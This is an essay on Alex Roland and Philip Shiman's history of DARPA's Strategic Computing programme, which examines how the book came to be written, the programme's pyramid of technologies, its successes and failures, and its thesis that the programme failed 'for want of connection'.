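# Alex Roland's history of Strategic Computing, DARPA's attempt to build machine intelligence, 1983–1993

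## Alex Roland, the commissioned book and the programme it describes

Alex Roland (born 1944) is an American historian of technology and war, and professor emeritus of history at Duke University. With Philip Shiman he wrote the standard history of Strategic Computing (SC), a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. DARPA spent about $1 billion on SC between 1983 and 1993, aiming to build computers that would see, hear, speak and reason much as people do. It never reached that goal, though the work produced useful components, and Roland judges that the money probably did as much good as most government research money does. DARPA commissioned the history, quarrelled with the historians over who controlled it, and stopped paying before they had finished.

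Roland graduated from the US Naval Academy in 1966, took a master's degree at the University of Hawaii and completed his doctorate at Duke in 1974. He worked as a historian at NASA from 1973 to 1981. On his faculty page, Duke University's *Alex Roland*, he calls those years rewarding but says he has come to believe NASA lost its way after the Apollo moon landings. His subjects range from Bronze Age chariots to twentieth-century computers. Duke's list of his works includes a 1985 history of NASA's predecessor and a 1987 article that describes the Space Shuttle as ruinously expensive and as one of a series of "space spectaculars". Two later articles ask whether military technology is deterministic, developing by its own logic and leaving people little say. So he came to SC with experience writing the history of a government research agency, and probably with some distrust of agencies that sell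 large projects as spectacles.

### The programme and its pyramid

Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, trace the programme to a proposal that Robert Kahn, head of DARPA's computing office, wrote in September 1982. Kahn thought that chips, computer architecture (the arrangement of processors and memory inside a machine) and artificial intelligence were all ready for large advances at the same time. After several rewrites, DARPA issued the plan on 28 October 1983, and President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December. DARPA first called the programme the Strategic Computing Initiative because the money was in addition to its existing spending on computing, and in Washington "initiative" signals new funds. DARPA's director dropped the word in 1984, when the agency no longer had to sell the programme.

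DARPA's managers treated building an intelligent machine as a single problem with interlocking parts, which they drew as a pyramid and meant to advance together. By contrast, research agencies usually take up one problem after another, or fund a whole field and hope it does well.

The bottom layer was infrastructure, which included networks, computers for the researchers, and shared services such as MOSIS, through which university researchers could have their own chip designs made. The second was microelectronics, where the planners wanted faster chips, some of them made of gallium arsenide, which withstands the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion better than silicon does. The third layer was architectures. Most computers of the time passed every instruction through one processor in sequence, and DARPA wanted machines that split a problem among many processors working at once. The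 fourth layer, artificial intelligence, would run on these machines. The plan narrowed it to vision, speech, natural language and expert systems (programs that reason with if-then rules written down from human specialists). Kahn's draft of May 1983 called for a computer that could follow connected speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy cockpit. The fifth layer was military applications, and above it was the programme's goal, "a broad base of machine intelligence technology".

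The plan called the three middle layers (chips, architectures and AI) the technology base. Roland also uses the phrase for the general stock of tools and trained researchers, as opposed to finished military systems. Progress would rise through the pyramid, with better chips making faster machines possible and faster machines providing the power to run the AI that the applications needed. The plan's text also described the reverse, with the applications setting the requirements for everything beneath them.

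Strategic Computing began with three applications, one for each armed service. The Autonomous Land Vehicle would be an unmanned scout, able to cross 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, plan its route, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back. The planners estimated it needed an expert system of about 6,500 rules that could fire 7,000 a second. Expert systems of 1983 held about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 a second. Its vision needed at least 10 billion instructions a second, while the machines of the day managed 30 to 40 million, and the whole computer had to fit into 15 cubic feet. The Pilot's Associate would help a combat pilot with everything from monitoring the hydraulics to tactics, fast enough to be useful in a fight. Battle Management, for the navy, would estimate the enemy's forces from uncertain information, generate options for a strike, simulate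 them and draw up an operations plan. During 1984 DARPA divided Battle Management into three programmes, one of them for the army.

AI received the smallest share of spending in fiscal 1984, the first full year, even though the programme was billed as an attempt to build machine intelligence. Of the $49.1 million spent, microelectronics took 29.8 per cent, infrastructure 23.4, architectures 19.1, the applications 14.7 and AI 13. Roland and Shiman attribute this to projects near the bottom of the pyramid already running, while AI and the applications needed more planning before they could absorb much money.

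### Four people and a quiet end

Kahn ran the Information Processing Techniques Office, DARPA's computing office, from 1979 to 1985. He had helped design the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and he and Vinton Cerf devised the protocols that let separate networks exchange data. He wanted to build the technology base and trusted that uses would follow.

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981 to 1985, was an electrical engineer who had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. He wanted named applications with dates, partly because he had to sell the programme to Congress. Lynn Conway came to DARPA in August 1983 from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where she had worked with Carver Mead on a standard method of chip design. While Kahn was in hospital for surgery, Cooper had her rewrite the plan. Kahn found her version inflammatory but agreed to supply the timetables Cooper still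 wanted, on condition that the document name no author.

All three left within about six months of one another in 1985. Stephen Squires, who had come from the National Security Agency to manage the architectures programme, stayed. He favoured what he called gray coding, which meant changing one component of a machine at a time so that faults were easy to trace. By 1991 he headed one of the two offices into which DARPA had split its computing research, and he was aiming for a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. High performance computing, the pursuit of very fast numerical computers, had by then replaced machine intelligence as DARPA's aim. SC ended on 30 June 1993. Roland and Shiman write that "only the accountants noticed." Squires lost his post that August, after complaints that DARPA had favoured two computer makers over their rivals.

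### The price, to the cent

The $1 billion figure for SC is rounded from $1,000,417,775.68. Roland and Shiman never found an accounting of the money while they worked under contract. On 19 May 1998, after the contract had ended, Roland filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that gives the public a right to federal records, asking how much money SC had received, from what sources, and how DARPA had spent it. In July the Defense Department sent him two undated documents, each labelled with a DARPA account code. One was four pages long and listed $41,817,979.00 for fiscal years 1983 to 1986. The other was forty-four pages long and listed $958,599,796.68 for 1984 to 1993. Roland added the two amounts to get the total. Neither document shows where the money came from, or whether the sums are commitments or actual payments.

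The cents should not impress anyone too much. The two documents contain a single item from before fiscal 1984, $601,984 for a computer project at Columbia University, yet in the body of the book Cooper diverts $6.13 million of fiscal 1983 money to the programme. (Both can be true, if DARPA assigned the money in one year and spent most of it in the next.)

Secret funds are the larger uncertainty. The Defense Department pays for its secret programmes by taking a share from the open ones, so a published budget may overstate or understate what a programme had. The historians heard, without documentary evidence, that such "black money" had moved both into and out of SC. Elias Kallis, a former director of programme management in Kahn's old office, estimated that the two flows about cancelled out. The public total is therefore probably close, though only his estimate supports this.

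### How the book came about

In March 1992 Keith Uncapher, a computer researcher with long ties to DARPA, approached Roland on the recommendation of two historians who sat on a DARPA panel for the project. Roland proposed a 400-page history that would take three years, with Shiman as research associate. That November Roland and Shiman met Squires, whose office would pay for the book. In the preface to the book, Roland recalls Squires's remarkable intelligence, his "petulant imperiousness" and the permanent Disneyworld pass he wore on a chain around his neck. Squires wanted them to work mainly from interviews with him and his colleagues, and to tell the story as those people saw it. Roland and Shiman said they would need other evidence to check that account against. Roland now thinks that each side left the meeting believing the other had given way.

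The contract, which ran from DARPA through a navy centre and a private subcontractor to Duke, took eight months to settle because the parties disagreed over control of the findings. Duke wanted to promise the historians' "best effort" to explain the programme, while DARPA's agents wanted a manuscript that DARPA found acceptable. A change of subcontractor settled the dispute on Duke's terms, but another change eighteen months later reopened it. The second contract, of February 1995, kept the "best efforts" wording but required the buyer's approval before publication.

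By then DARPA had removed Squires, and his permanent successor, Howard Frank, decided to cancel the project. Frank objected to DARPA's sponsoring the history, not to the history itself, because a favourable book would look like a whitewash and DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one. He then agreed to keep paying, but changed his mind again. Roland heard that enough money to finish the work was already on its way, but he could not get this in writing and ended the project himself. The money had in fact run out, and he and Duke covered the shortfall. MIT Press published the book in 2002.

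The title page reads "Alex Roland with Philip Shiman", which understates Shiman's contribution. Over almost four years, he did most of the research and conducted most of the interviews, alone or with Roland, before leaving when the funding stopped. He also drafted four of the ten chapters: chapter 5 on architectures, chapter 7 on the Autonomous Land Vehicle, and chapters 8 and 9 on the programme's middle years and disappearance. Much of the book's material on machines and their builders therefore began with him. The introduction and conclusion use the phrase "this study" and do not separate the two men's views.

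### What the historians could and could not see

DARPA had promised free access to its records. Roland and Shiman got less than that, but more than an outsider could have obtained through Freedom of Information requests. Nobody refused them outright. DARPA's deputy director said in an interview that denying them unclassified documents made no sense, but did not answer their letter following up on the point. Roland does not suspect a cover-up. He says the staff believed they knew the story and could not see why historians wanted papers they considered irrelevant to it.

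When DARPA moved offices in the early 1990s, its computing staff ignored repeated warnings to pack, and most of their files were thrown away. Squires kept a private archive of sixty or seventy boxes in a contractor's storeroom for a book of his own. Although the historians could officially open them only in his presence, Shiman went back without him, looked through about a dozen, and judged them interesting but not essential. Conway brought stacks of documents to her interview but declined to show them, citing an agreement she had signed on leaving. Ronald Ohlander, who had managed the AI work, handed over his complete e-mail from his DARPA years. The historians got better documents from the attics and garages of former employees than from DARPA. More than one veteran said that the real record was in the e-mail, but the historians saw almost none besides Ohlander's.

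The book relies on people's memories. It lists about seventy interviews by the two historians and eighteen from an earlier history of DARPA's computing office. The veterans were generous with their time but guarded about one another. Kahn, like many of his colleagues, told the historians to concentrate on the technology and discount people and politics. Squires told them that the leaders had made many mistakes, but that the historians would have to find them for themselves. At one meeting the project's advisers dismissed a document because its writers had shaped it to please Congress. When the historians asked them to name any Strategic Computing document that one could take at face value, they could not. Roland took the warning seriously, but he also noticed that it served the participants, whose recollections carry more authority if no document is reliable.

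Roland and Shiman tried to check memories and documents against each other, and gave some weight to points on which the participants agreed, though they concede that such agreement sometimes revealed only a shared misconception. These methods work well for the sequence of plans, contracts and budgets, for which documents survive, but less well for motives and for the personal quarrels that the veterans would not discuss for the record.

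The historians interviewed Kahn and Squires four times each, Conway twice and Cooper once. That imbalance may have influenced the book's preference for Kahn's approach, building the technology base first, over Cooper's named applications with dates. The acknowledgements also show that the historians grew close to some of their subjects. Roland became good friends with Clinton Kelly, who managed the land vehicle programme, although Shiman drafted the chapter on that vehicle. Uncapher, who recruited Roland and read the whole manuscript, had led the University of Southern California institute that ran MOSIS. The book ranks infrastructure, with MOSIS at its centre, among SC's clearest successes. That praise may well be deserved, but an outsider's assessment of MOSIS would be useful.

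## Connection: the book's explanation of why the programme failed

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection", by which they mean integration at three levels. DARPA's managers, the researchers they funded and the engineers who would turn research into products had to share an idea of what they were building. The components had to work together, with new chips running in new computers and those computers running the AI software. Finally, the finished technology had to reach users in the armed services or the commercial market.

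Connecting a component is a different achievement from getting it to work. A parallel computer may run its test programs quickly, but it connects with nothing if nobody can write useful software for it or if the people who need it never receive one.

The historians borrow their idea of a technological system from Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks. Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a component whose slow progress holds back the rest of the system. The term comes from warfare, where a salient is a bulge where an army's front line has pushed ahead and a reverse salient is a stretch that has fallen behind. DARPA meant to advance all parts of the programme together, so finding and fixing reverse salients was a large part of the job.

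### The contrast with Apollo

Roland and Shiman begin with the pyramid, whose layers depended on one another, so machine intelligence needed every part to work and to work with the rest. A plan can bring such parts together if they exist or if engineers already know how to make them. NASA did this with the Apollo spacecraft, which had more than seven million parts that all had to be compatible. Roland and Shiman think NASA succeeded because the components were "in hand or within reach". When one lagged, enough money and effort would let it catch up.

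SC's most important parts, by contrast, had not yet been invented, but DARPA's planners still set dates for them. They recommended the Butterfly, a parallel computer from the firm Bolt, Beranek & Newman (BBN), for simulations in the battle management programme, although its evaluation was not due until the third quarter of fiscal 1986. They called such items critical path technologies because an application depended on their arriving on schedule. Application managers had to decide whether to trust the schedule or look for something already on the market. The final plan dropped other parts altogether, including the Josephson junction, a fast switch that works only near absolute zero. Early drafts had given the junction a large place, but it proved too hard to manufacture and maintain.

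The historians conclude from this that no rational plan could have connected the parts in advance, and they find it hard to see how SC might have succeeded. The reasoning seems sound if one can tell which parts are achievable, which is much easier afterwards. Apollo's engineers also had much to develop when they started, and the historians give that comparison only a few sentences in the book's conclusion. They open the same chapter by arguing that research programmes do not differ from the systems they produce, since both need integration, and close it by saying that research and development "works differently". The two statements are compatible only if research needs integration as much as engineering does but its integration cannot be scheduled.

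### Expert systems

In 1983 expert systems looked within reach. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, had led the work on DENDRAL, a 1960s program that identified molecules from laboratory measurements. His team interviewed specialists to get the program's rules and built an inference engine to apply them to new cases. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's success depended mainly on the quantity and quality of its expert knowledge. By the mid-1980s the Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that XCON, an expert system that configured the company's computers to suit customers, was saving it $40 million a year.

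DARPA promised groups of cooperating expert systems that would run 30,000 rules at 12,000 rules a second. Existing systems had 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second. The fifteenfold increase in the number of rules was a harder target than the 120-fold to 240-fold increase in speed, because people had to supply the rules, while the speed could come from faster computers.

MYCIN, a Stanford program for medical diagnosis, shows how slow that was. Its 475 rules took twenty person-years to produce, or about 24 rules per person-year. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years (30,000 ÷ 475 × 20), which is 126 people working for a decade. Faster computers would not have shortened the interviews with specialists. This estimate is not in the book, and it is rough, since MYCIN was a pioneering system and later teams probably worked faster. Size was also a problem. In 1992 Frederick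 Hayes-Roth, chief scientist of one of DARPA's contractors, wrote that the field still had no theory of how to organise knowledge so that rule-based systems could grow and remain intelligible.

DARPA hoped to get round the problem with a shell, which is an expert system without the rules for a particular subject. Stanford's researchers had already made one from MYCIN by keeping its inference engine and letting users load rules on another subject. DARPA wanted a shell general enough for all its military applications. Roland and Shiman call this goal the "generic expert system", a phrase DARPA's planners did not use. Saul Amarel, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1985 to 1987, thought the idea a contradiction in terms, because an expert is by definition an expert in something. Even with a shell, somebody would still have to find the rules for each application.

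In 1984 DARPA gave the job to two small Californian companies that Feigenbaum had helped to start. Teknowledge received $1.8 million for two years, and IntelliCorp, which had begun by selling biologists access to gene-cloning software, received about $1.3 million. IntelliCorp specified a shell that would reason about several hypothetical situations at once, plan, explain its conclusions, and keep track of the assumptions behind each conclusion. It would also include a blackboard, a shared store through which separate modules exchange results. Researchers had worked on all of these features before, but nobody had combined them in a single program.

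Neither company managed it. Teknowledge's shell, ABE, was late and did less than promised. Developers used it to prototype a planning system for the Pacific fleet and to model the Pilot's Associate, but Teknowledge could not sell it. ABE was written in LISP, the favourite language of AI researchers, while General Motors, a large investor in Teknowledge, wanted its expert systems in the more common C. DARPA's second contract ruled out paying for a translation, even though Kahn had written in 1983 that the programme would support C.

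Richard Fikes, who led the project at IntelliCorp, left in October 1987. The remaining researchers each worked on their own piece of the shell, and nobody worked on joining the pieces. By then Jack Schwartz, a mathematically minded sceptic about AI, had succeeded Amarel, and he told both companies to expect no more money for their shells after their current contracts. Both survived by building custom systems for clients.

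Schwartz's objection went deeper than missed deadlines. He argued in a 1987 encyclopedia article that AI had found no general principles by which a program could organise its own knowledge, and that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow subjects. If he was right, DARPA could not have built a generic shell, however well it managed the work. Roland and Shiman largely accept this, and judge the task impossible with the understanding of the time. Expert systems are therefore a better example of their claim that the key parts still needed inventing than of the claim that the trouble was connecting those parts.

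### The parts that worked

MOSIS, the chip-making service, made small orders of chips affordable. A single production run at a commercial chip factory cost $50,000 to $60,000 in the late 1980s, far too much for a student or a small laboratory with one design to test. The Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California collected designs over the ARPANET, put many of them on one silicon wafer and bought a run. It then tested the chips, cut them apart and posted them back. A researcher could get a chip for as little as $258, usually in about two months.

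This depended on the design rules that Mead and Conway had worked out in the 1970s, which expressed every distance on a chip as a multiple of one unit, λ. A contact hole 1λ wide, for example, had to sit over a metal strip at least 2λ wide, with 3λ between neighbouring strips. When factories learned to make finer features, the same design could be made smaller by reducing λ. The institute also allowed for defects. If 40 per cent of chips of a given kind usually failed, it put three copies on the wafer, which gave a chance of 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent, that at least one would work.

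MOSIS handled more than 12,000 projects in the 1980s, including early processors from Berkeley and Stanford with deliberately simple instruction sets. These processors became the basis of successful commercial computers. The service started in January 1981, before SC began, so DARPA was expanding something that already worked, which supports the argument from Apollo. MOSIS also connected people without a master plan, because designers and factories could work to the same rules without knowing each other's schedules.

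DARPA's other large purchase for researchers soon became outdated. By the end of 1985 it had spent more than $8 million on over 100 LISP machines, computers specialised for AI programming. By early 1986 the researchers were asking for general-purpose workstations, which could run LISP at a third or a quarter of the price. The Good Science Project, which studies research funding, draws on Roland and Shiman's chapter to compare this purchase with MOSIS. It argues that MOSIS ran less risk because it paid for time on other firms' equipment and could move to another factory, while DARPA was left owning outdated machines. The comparison is fair, and it suggests that DARPA did best where it relied least on a single forecast of the next component.

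Even MOSIS could delay work in the layers above it. It planned to offer chips with features of 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) in 1983 but did not do so until 1988. BBN was counting on finer chips for Monarch, a much larger successor to the Butterfly. The delay, rising costs and BBN's own design changes helped end that project in 1989.

The parallel computers were the programme's most visible success. Danny Hillis, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed the Connection Machine around tens of thousands of very simple processors, each with its own small memory. A conventional host computer sent the same instruction to all the processors at once, and each carried it out on its own data. Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, finished a version with about 65,000 processors by the end of 1985, well ahead of schedule.

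Intel's Touchstone series followed Squires's practice of changing one thing at a time. The first machine added new input and output equipment to an existing Intel processor, the second used a faster processor, and the third, Delta, used a new communications network. In May 1991 a Delta with 128 nodes reached 8.6 billion arithmetic operations a second, then a record. DARPA had wanted Delta only as a test of the network, but a group of scientists liked it so much that they raised money to have it produced. Delta did connect with users, though they were scientists with numerical problems rather than the military users of intelligent machines DARPA had in mind in 1983.

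Speech recognition is the best counterexample to the claim that AI failed in general. Researchers divided spoken English into 48 basic sounds plus silence. They used statistical models to estimate which sounds a recording contained, then chose between candidate words by how often word sequences occur. For example, "right" and "write" sound the same, but "turn right" is much more common than "turn write". Speech recognition probably progressed because these statistics come from recorded speech and text, so more computing power helped in a way it could not for someone interviewing a specialist to get rules.

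The book is less clear about how far speech recognition got. In their chapter on AI, Roland and Shiman say that systems recognising 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker were running by the end of SC, and that results exceeded the plan. Their later chapters describe more modest results. In autumn 1989 the Sphinx system recognised 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy, at close to the speed of speech. The following spring, the systems still could not cope with noise or stress, so they were not ready for a noisy cockpit. The programme's manager was then aiming for 5,000 words of spontaneous speech by 1993.

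### Why parallel computers did little for AI

Hillis had designed the Connection Machine for AI, and some AI tasks suited it. To smooth an image, for instance, it could assign each pixel to its own processor and average every pixel with its neighbours at once. Most symbolic reasoning does not divide up like this. If one rule depends on another's conclusion, the computer has to apply them in order, so a chain of ten such rules takes ten steps even with 65,000 processors.

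Programs that could in principle run in parallel were also very hard to write, and many Connection Machines seem to have sat idle in laboratories for lack of software. More computing power did not always help, either. Vision suited parallel machines better than most of AI did, but it gained little from them because nobody had an algorithm that could reliably interpret the images they processed.

DARPA made things worse when its budget shrank in 1986. Funds for the architectures programme fell from nearly $40 million in January to less than $25 million by August. Squires cut the work on prototype machines by less than 4 per cent and the rest of his programme, including general software and programming tools, by 86 per cent. DARPA also bought far fewer machines for other researchers, so some of the applications, including the Autonomous Land Vehicle, never got the expected parallel computers.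 Roland and Shiman think the loss to software development can hardly be exaggerated.

### The missing network

The plan for SC's infrastructure included networking, Kahn's old field. But Barry Leiner, who managed DARPA's network research, declined to join. He had enough money for the work that was turning the ARPANET into the internet, and he feared that a billion-dollar programme would attract scrutiny and opposition. Networking became part of SC only in the late 1980s, by which time the National Science Foundation had taken over the lead in government support for it. Roland and Shiman call its earlier absence the great gap in the infrastructure programme.

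The computer scientist Jonathan Bowen, who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education (*Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, 2004), finds the omission odd given Kahn's background. He points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while SC was spending huge sums on AI, and wonders what might have happened if DARPA had put the money into networks instead.

Leaving networking out of SC probably mattered less than it might seem. Leiner's research went ahead on DARPA's ordinary budget, and he did not think lack of money held it back. The workstations that SC bought also increased demand for networks. Berners-Lee's example suggests that the next important step did not need a large programme. Networks would not have supplied the missing rules or vision algorithms either. The omission is better evidence of how loosely SC's parts were connected than of why it failed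 to produce intelligent machines.

### One failed component, or a failure to connect?

A sceptic might say that "want of connection" just means the AI software did not work. Roland and Shiman come close to agreeing. They call software the weak link throughout the programme, and they write that if one component did not connect, the system did not connect. By that definition, any component's failure is also a failure of connection, so the term adds nothing to the explanation. They also treat connection as DARPA's goal, the explanation of what went wrong and the test of success, so it is hard to imagine evidence that would count against their thesis.

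Still, the book describes failures of connection that a shortage of good AI does not explain. ABE was written in the wrong programming language for an important customer. Working parallel computers did not reach the teams waiting for them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who lacked security clearances built an expert system for an aircraft carrier. Navy staff removed the secret data each time they sent a version back, so the researchers had to guess what their own program would contain, though the navy still found it useful. IntelliCorp is the historians' best example, because its staff made progress on separate pieces of the shell but nobody put them together.

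Even if DARPA had fixed all of this, it would still have had no quick way to collect 30,000 rules, no general method of reasoning across subjects and no reliable way to interpret an image. Nothing in the book suggests that better coordination would have produced these methods, and Schwartz's criticism suggests that it would not. Their absence is enough to explain why SC fell short of machine intelligence. The failures of connection meant that SC's good components did less for one another, and for the armed services, than they could have done.

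Roland and Shiman's argument about planning is stronger. DARPA scheduled when parts would be joined before anyone knew what those parts would be, and the Josephson junction, the LISP machines and Monarch all show how quickly such a schedule could go wrong. That claim would hold even if all of SC's failures turned out to be failures of AI software.

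## Promises, foreign rivalry and accountability for public money

Cooper set dates for machines that nobody yet knew how to build, largely because he had to sell the program to Congress. In September 1982 Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, for research whose results he would not predict. Members of Congress and their aides told Cooper privately that they might find that much money, but only for a hard-hitting proposal with a clear payoff.

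Cooper, Kahn and Conway argued that the programme would build up the technology base, keep the United States ahead of Japan and give the armed services useful products. They changed the order of these arguments to suit the audience. Computer researchers were the easiest to persuade, because the money was new and didn't threaten existing grants. Many of them doubted the claims but thought the exaggeration was DARPA's problem. At a 1985 conference, one participant said the programme was already a success because "We've got the money."

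The Pentagon was nearly as easy to persuade. President Reagan was building up the armed forces, and Richard DeLauer, Cooper's friend and superior, told Cooper that the defence budget would double in five years. Roland and Shiman write that Reagan practically doubled it in his first year, but John Alic corrects them in his 2003 review, *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology. He writes that spending rose 18 per cent from 1981 to 1982, or 9 per cent after inflation. Generals had little interest in chip design, but they could see the use of a robot scout.

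DeLauer also asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to study military uses of the new computers. The panel endorsed DARPA's applications in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money. Two members dissented, including Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers. He wrote that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable" and recommended small, powerful "super microcomputers", which the market was already improving. Roland and Shiman think he foresaw an important development that SC missed.

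### Japan as a threat and a lever

Congress cared most about Japan. In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. Americans had some reason to worry, because Japanese firms had already captured the market for memory chips. Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that AI would be next. Other computer scientists called Feigenbaum "chicken little", but he impressed a House committee. He had long received DARPA money, and he had helped to start the two companies that DARPA later paid to build expert-system shells. He therefore stood to gain if Congress acted on his advice, though he may well have believed every word of it.

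In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He urged the agency to spend much more than the $50 million Cooper was requesting for the first year.

Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and come back unworried, because they thought the Japanese were far behind in AI and had chosen the wrong approach. They still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, and he said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. Kahn also changed the enemy between drafts, from Japan in September 1982 to the Soviet Union in May 1983. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was sincerely alarmed and wrote to the heads of American computer companies.

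Japan's Fifth Generation project did not overtake the United States. Its leaders had committed it to logic programming, in which a programmer writes down logical statements and the computer deduces the answer. Hewitt (2009) argues in *A historical perspective on developing foundations for iInfo information systems* that this made programs long-winded and slow, and that ordinary single processors improved too quickly for machines with many processors to compete. Japanese companies declined to turn the project's hardware into products. Their refusal is better evidence that the project fell short than Hewitt's diagnosis, because he had spent decades promoting a rival approach.

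Roland and Shiman report that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the SC years, so anyone who saw SC as the answer to Japan could call it a great success. But Roland and Shiman divide the credit among chip makers, industry consortia, Microsoft, and the film and games businesses that developed computer graphics. If Cooper and Kahn were right about Japan, the United States would probably have kept its lead without SC.

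Rivalry with Japan led President George Bush's administration to remove DARPA's director, Craig Fields, in April 1990. Fields had used agency money to support an American firm that was considering Japanese investors, and the administration thought that government should not pick commercial winners. Officials promoting high performance computing that year agreed to say little about competitiveness, because it sounded like industrial policy.

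### The argument about hype

Roland and Shiman argue from this history that politicians cannot judge the research themselves, so they need a simple picture of the result, and the more the research costs, the grander that picture has to be. Advocates promised that nuclear power would be too cheap to meter and that the Space Shuttle would make spaceflight routine. But ambitious research usually fails. The historians suggest that DARPA may fail in 85 per cent of its attempts, though they give no source for the figure. An agency that has promised success then has a reason to obscure the failure, so programmes escape critical review and nobody learns much from them.

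An 85 per cent failure rate matters less for a collection of projects than for a single machine. In 1987 DARPA's computing office had 153 projects under way. If 15 per cent of them succeeded, the 23 or so successes might well repay the cost of the rest. An intelligent machine, however, needed all its main parts to work. If it had four, each with an independent 15 per cent chance of success, the chance of all four working would be 0.15⁴, or about 1 in 2,000. This calculation is only illustrative and is not in the book, but it suggests how SC could be a reasonable way to spend research money even if its promise of an intelligent machine was hopeless.

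The historians' main evidence of concealment is the switch to high performance computing. In June 1983 Cooper told Congress that the military had little use for existing supercomputers, which did numerical calculations, and that SC would build machines for AI instead. By 1990 DARPA was pursuing faster numerical supercomputers. SC had almost vanished from the agency's published budget, where it was listed under "strategic technology", and Fields did not mention it in his briefings to Congress that year.

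The complaint is that DARPA never accounted to Congress for the goal it had dropped. The new goal was public. The White House science office published a plan for high performance computing in September 1989, and Congress held hearings and passed an act in 1991. Changing direction was also a sensible response to what the researchers had learned.

Roland and Shiman write that the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noticed the sleight of hand in 1993, when it was too late to matter. The GAO's assignment was narrower than this suggests. According to the opening letter of its report *High Performance Computing* (1993), the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee had asked how DARPA's high performance computing programme distributed computers, dealt with researchers, and balanced hardware against software. He did not ask whether SC had delivered what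 Cooper promised in 1983.

GAO concluded that DARPA would probably miss its target of a thousandfold increase in useful computing power by 1996 unless it put more effort into system software. DARPA had $275 million for this work in fiscal 1993, the largest share of an $800 million federal initiative. Squires had protected hardware at the expense of software in the 1986 budget cuts, and GAO found much the same imbalance seven years later. This is probably the best evidence for the historians' claim that agencies do not learn from programmes nobody reviews.

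*Strategic Computing* recommends that Congress require a post-mortem whenever it pays for a project on this scale. Imposing the requirement at the start would help, since DARPA's computing staff later threw away most of their files. The 1983 plan also contained plenty of numerical targets that a reviewer could have checked.

The danger is that managers who expect a review will choose safe projects, and something like this may have happened in SC's last years. Barry Boehm, who took over the programme in November 1989, picked a few small applications with well-defined aims. Roland and Shiman think he did so because DARPA might soon have to account for the $1 billion. One of his choices, DART, became the programme's most celebrated success.

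### DART and the case that the money was well spent

DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, helped military planners work out which ships and aircraft would carry which troops and equipment, by which routes, and where bottlenecks would occur. This took days or weeks by hand. DART reduced it to hours and could produce several plans for comparison. Its developers built a prototype in eight weeks over the winter of 1990–91, and the army used it to plan the move of VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

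People have made very large claims for DART. Roland and Shiman report, as hearsay, that it contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything SC spent on AI. An earlier US Department of Commerce report, from the mid-1990s, went much further, stating that DART repaid all the government's investment in AI and knowledge-based systems over 30 years. In a third version, DART had by 1995 offset 30 years of AI spending by DARPA alone.

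These sums differ widely. SC's AI programme received $19.8 million in 1986 and $22.9 million in 1987, so ten years at that rate would come to roughly $200 million. Thirty years of AI research across the whole government must have cost far more. The Commerce Department's version is the earliest of the three but also the broadest, and none of them includes a calculation of the savings. Some accounts say DART saved "millions of dollars", which would not cover even the smallest of these sums unless it means hundreds of millions. DART was evidently useful, but the claim that it repaid the research is poorly supported.

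The navy's experience is less famous but better documented. By 1987, an expert system called FRESH did work in ninety minutes that took the Pacific Fleet's staff fifteen hours, and the navy routinely used it to monitor which ships were ready for duty.

Roland and Shiman conclude that SC probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme, and more effectively than most. They may be right, but they do not compare it with any other programme closely enough to show it. Alic points out that they give no sense of what DARPA or other agencies spent on similar work before or afterwards. Roland and Shiman also say that their study cannot provide the technical and managerial appraisal SC deserves. Their favourable verdict is therefore an informed impression, and testing it would have been one of the first tasks of a post-mortem.

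### The protest and missile defence

The military products that appealed to the Pentagon alarmed some computer scientists. An electronic discussion group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which incorporated in March 1983. Two weeks later Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a plan to defend the United States against ballistic missiles.

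Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility feared that DARPA's unmanned scout would soon become a robot tank. They asked who would write its rules for opening fire and how it would recognise women and children. Many also suspected that Strategic Computing was a front for the Strategic Defense Initiative. Critics of missile defence argued that nobody could write an error-free program to control it, and that a mistake might start a nuclear war.

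The suspicion was reasonable, because Cooper said he had named both programmes, and DARPA announced SC to Congress three weeks after Reagan's speech. At a Senate hearing on missile defence, Cooper lost his temper with Joseph Biden, who replied that he did not want SDI "in the hands of a man like you". But Cooper doubted that SDI would work in his lifetime. He moved missile-defence research worth $300 million or $400 million (the book gives both figures) out of DARPA to be rid of it.

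Roland and Shiman found no evidence that SC was secretly working for SDI. The SDI office did later fund part of DARPA's work on computer architectures, contributing $209.2 million between fiscal 1987 and 1992 in return for Squires's help with SDI's own troubled programme. By 1990 SC also included a project to speed up planning for nuclear war. Its managers wanted to cut the time for revising the national war plan from eighteen months to three days, and for retargeting weapons from eight hours to three minutes. CPSR had been right to expect that SC might be involved in nuclear war, although this software was not an autonomous weapon.

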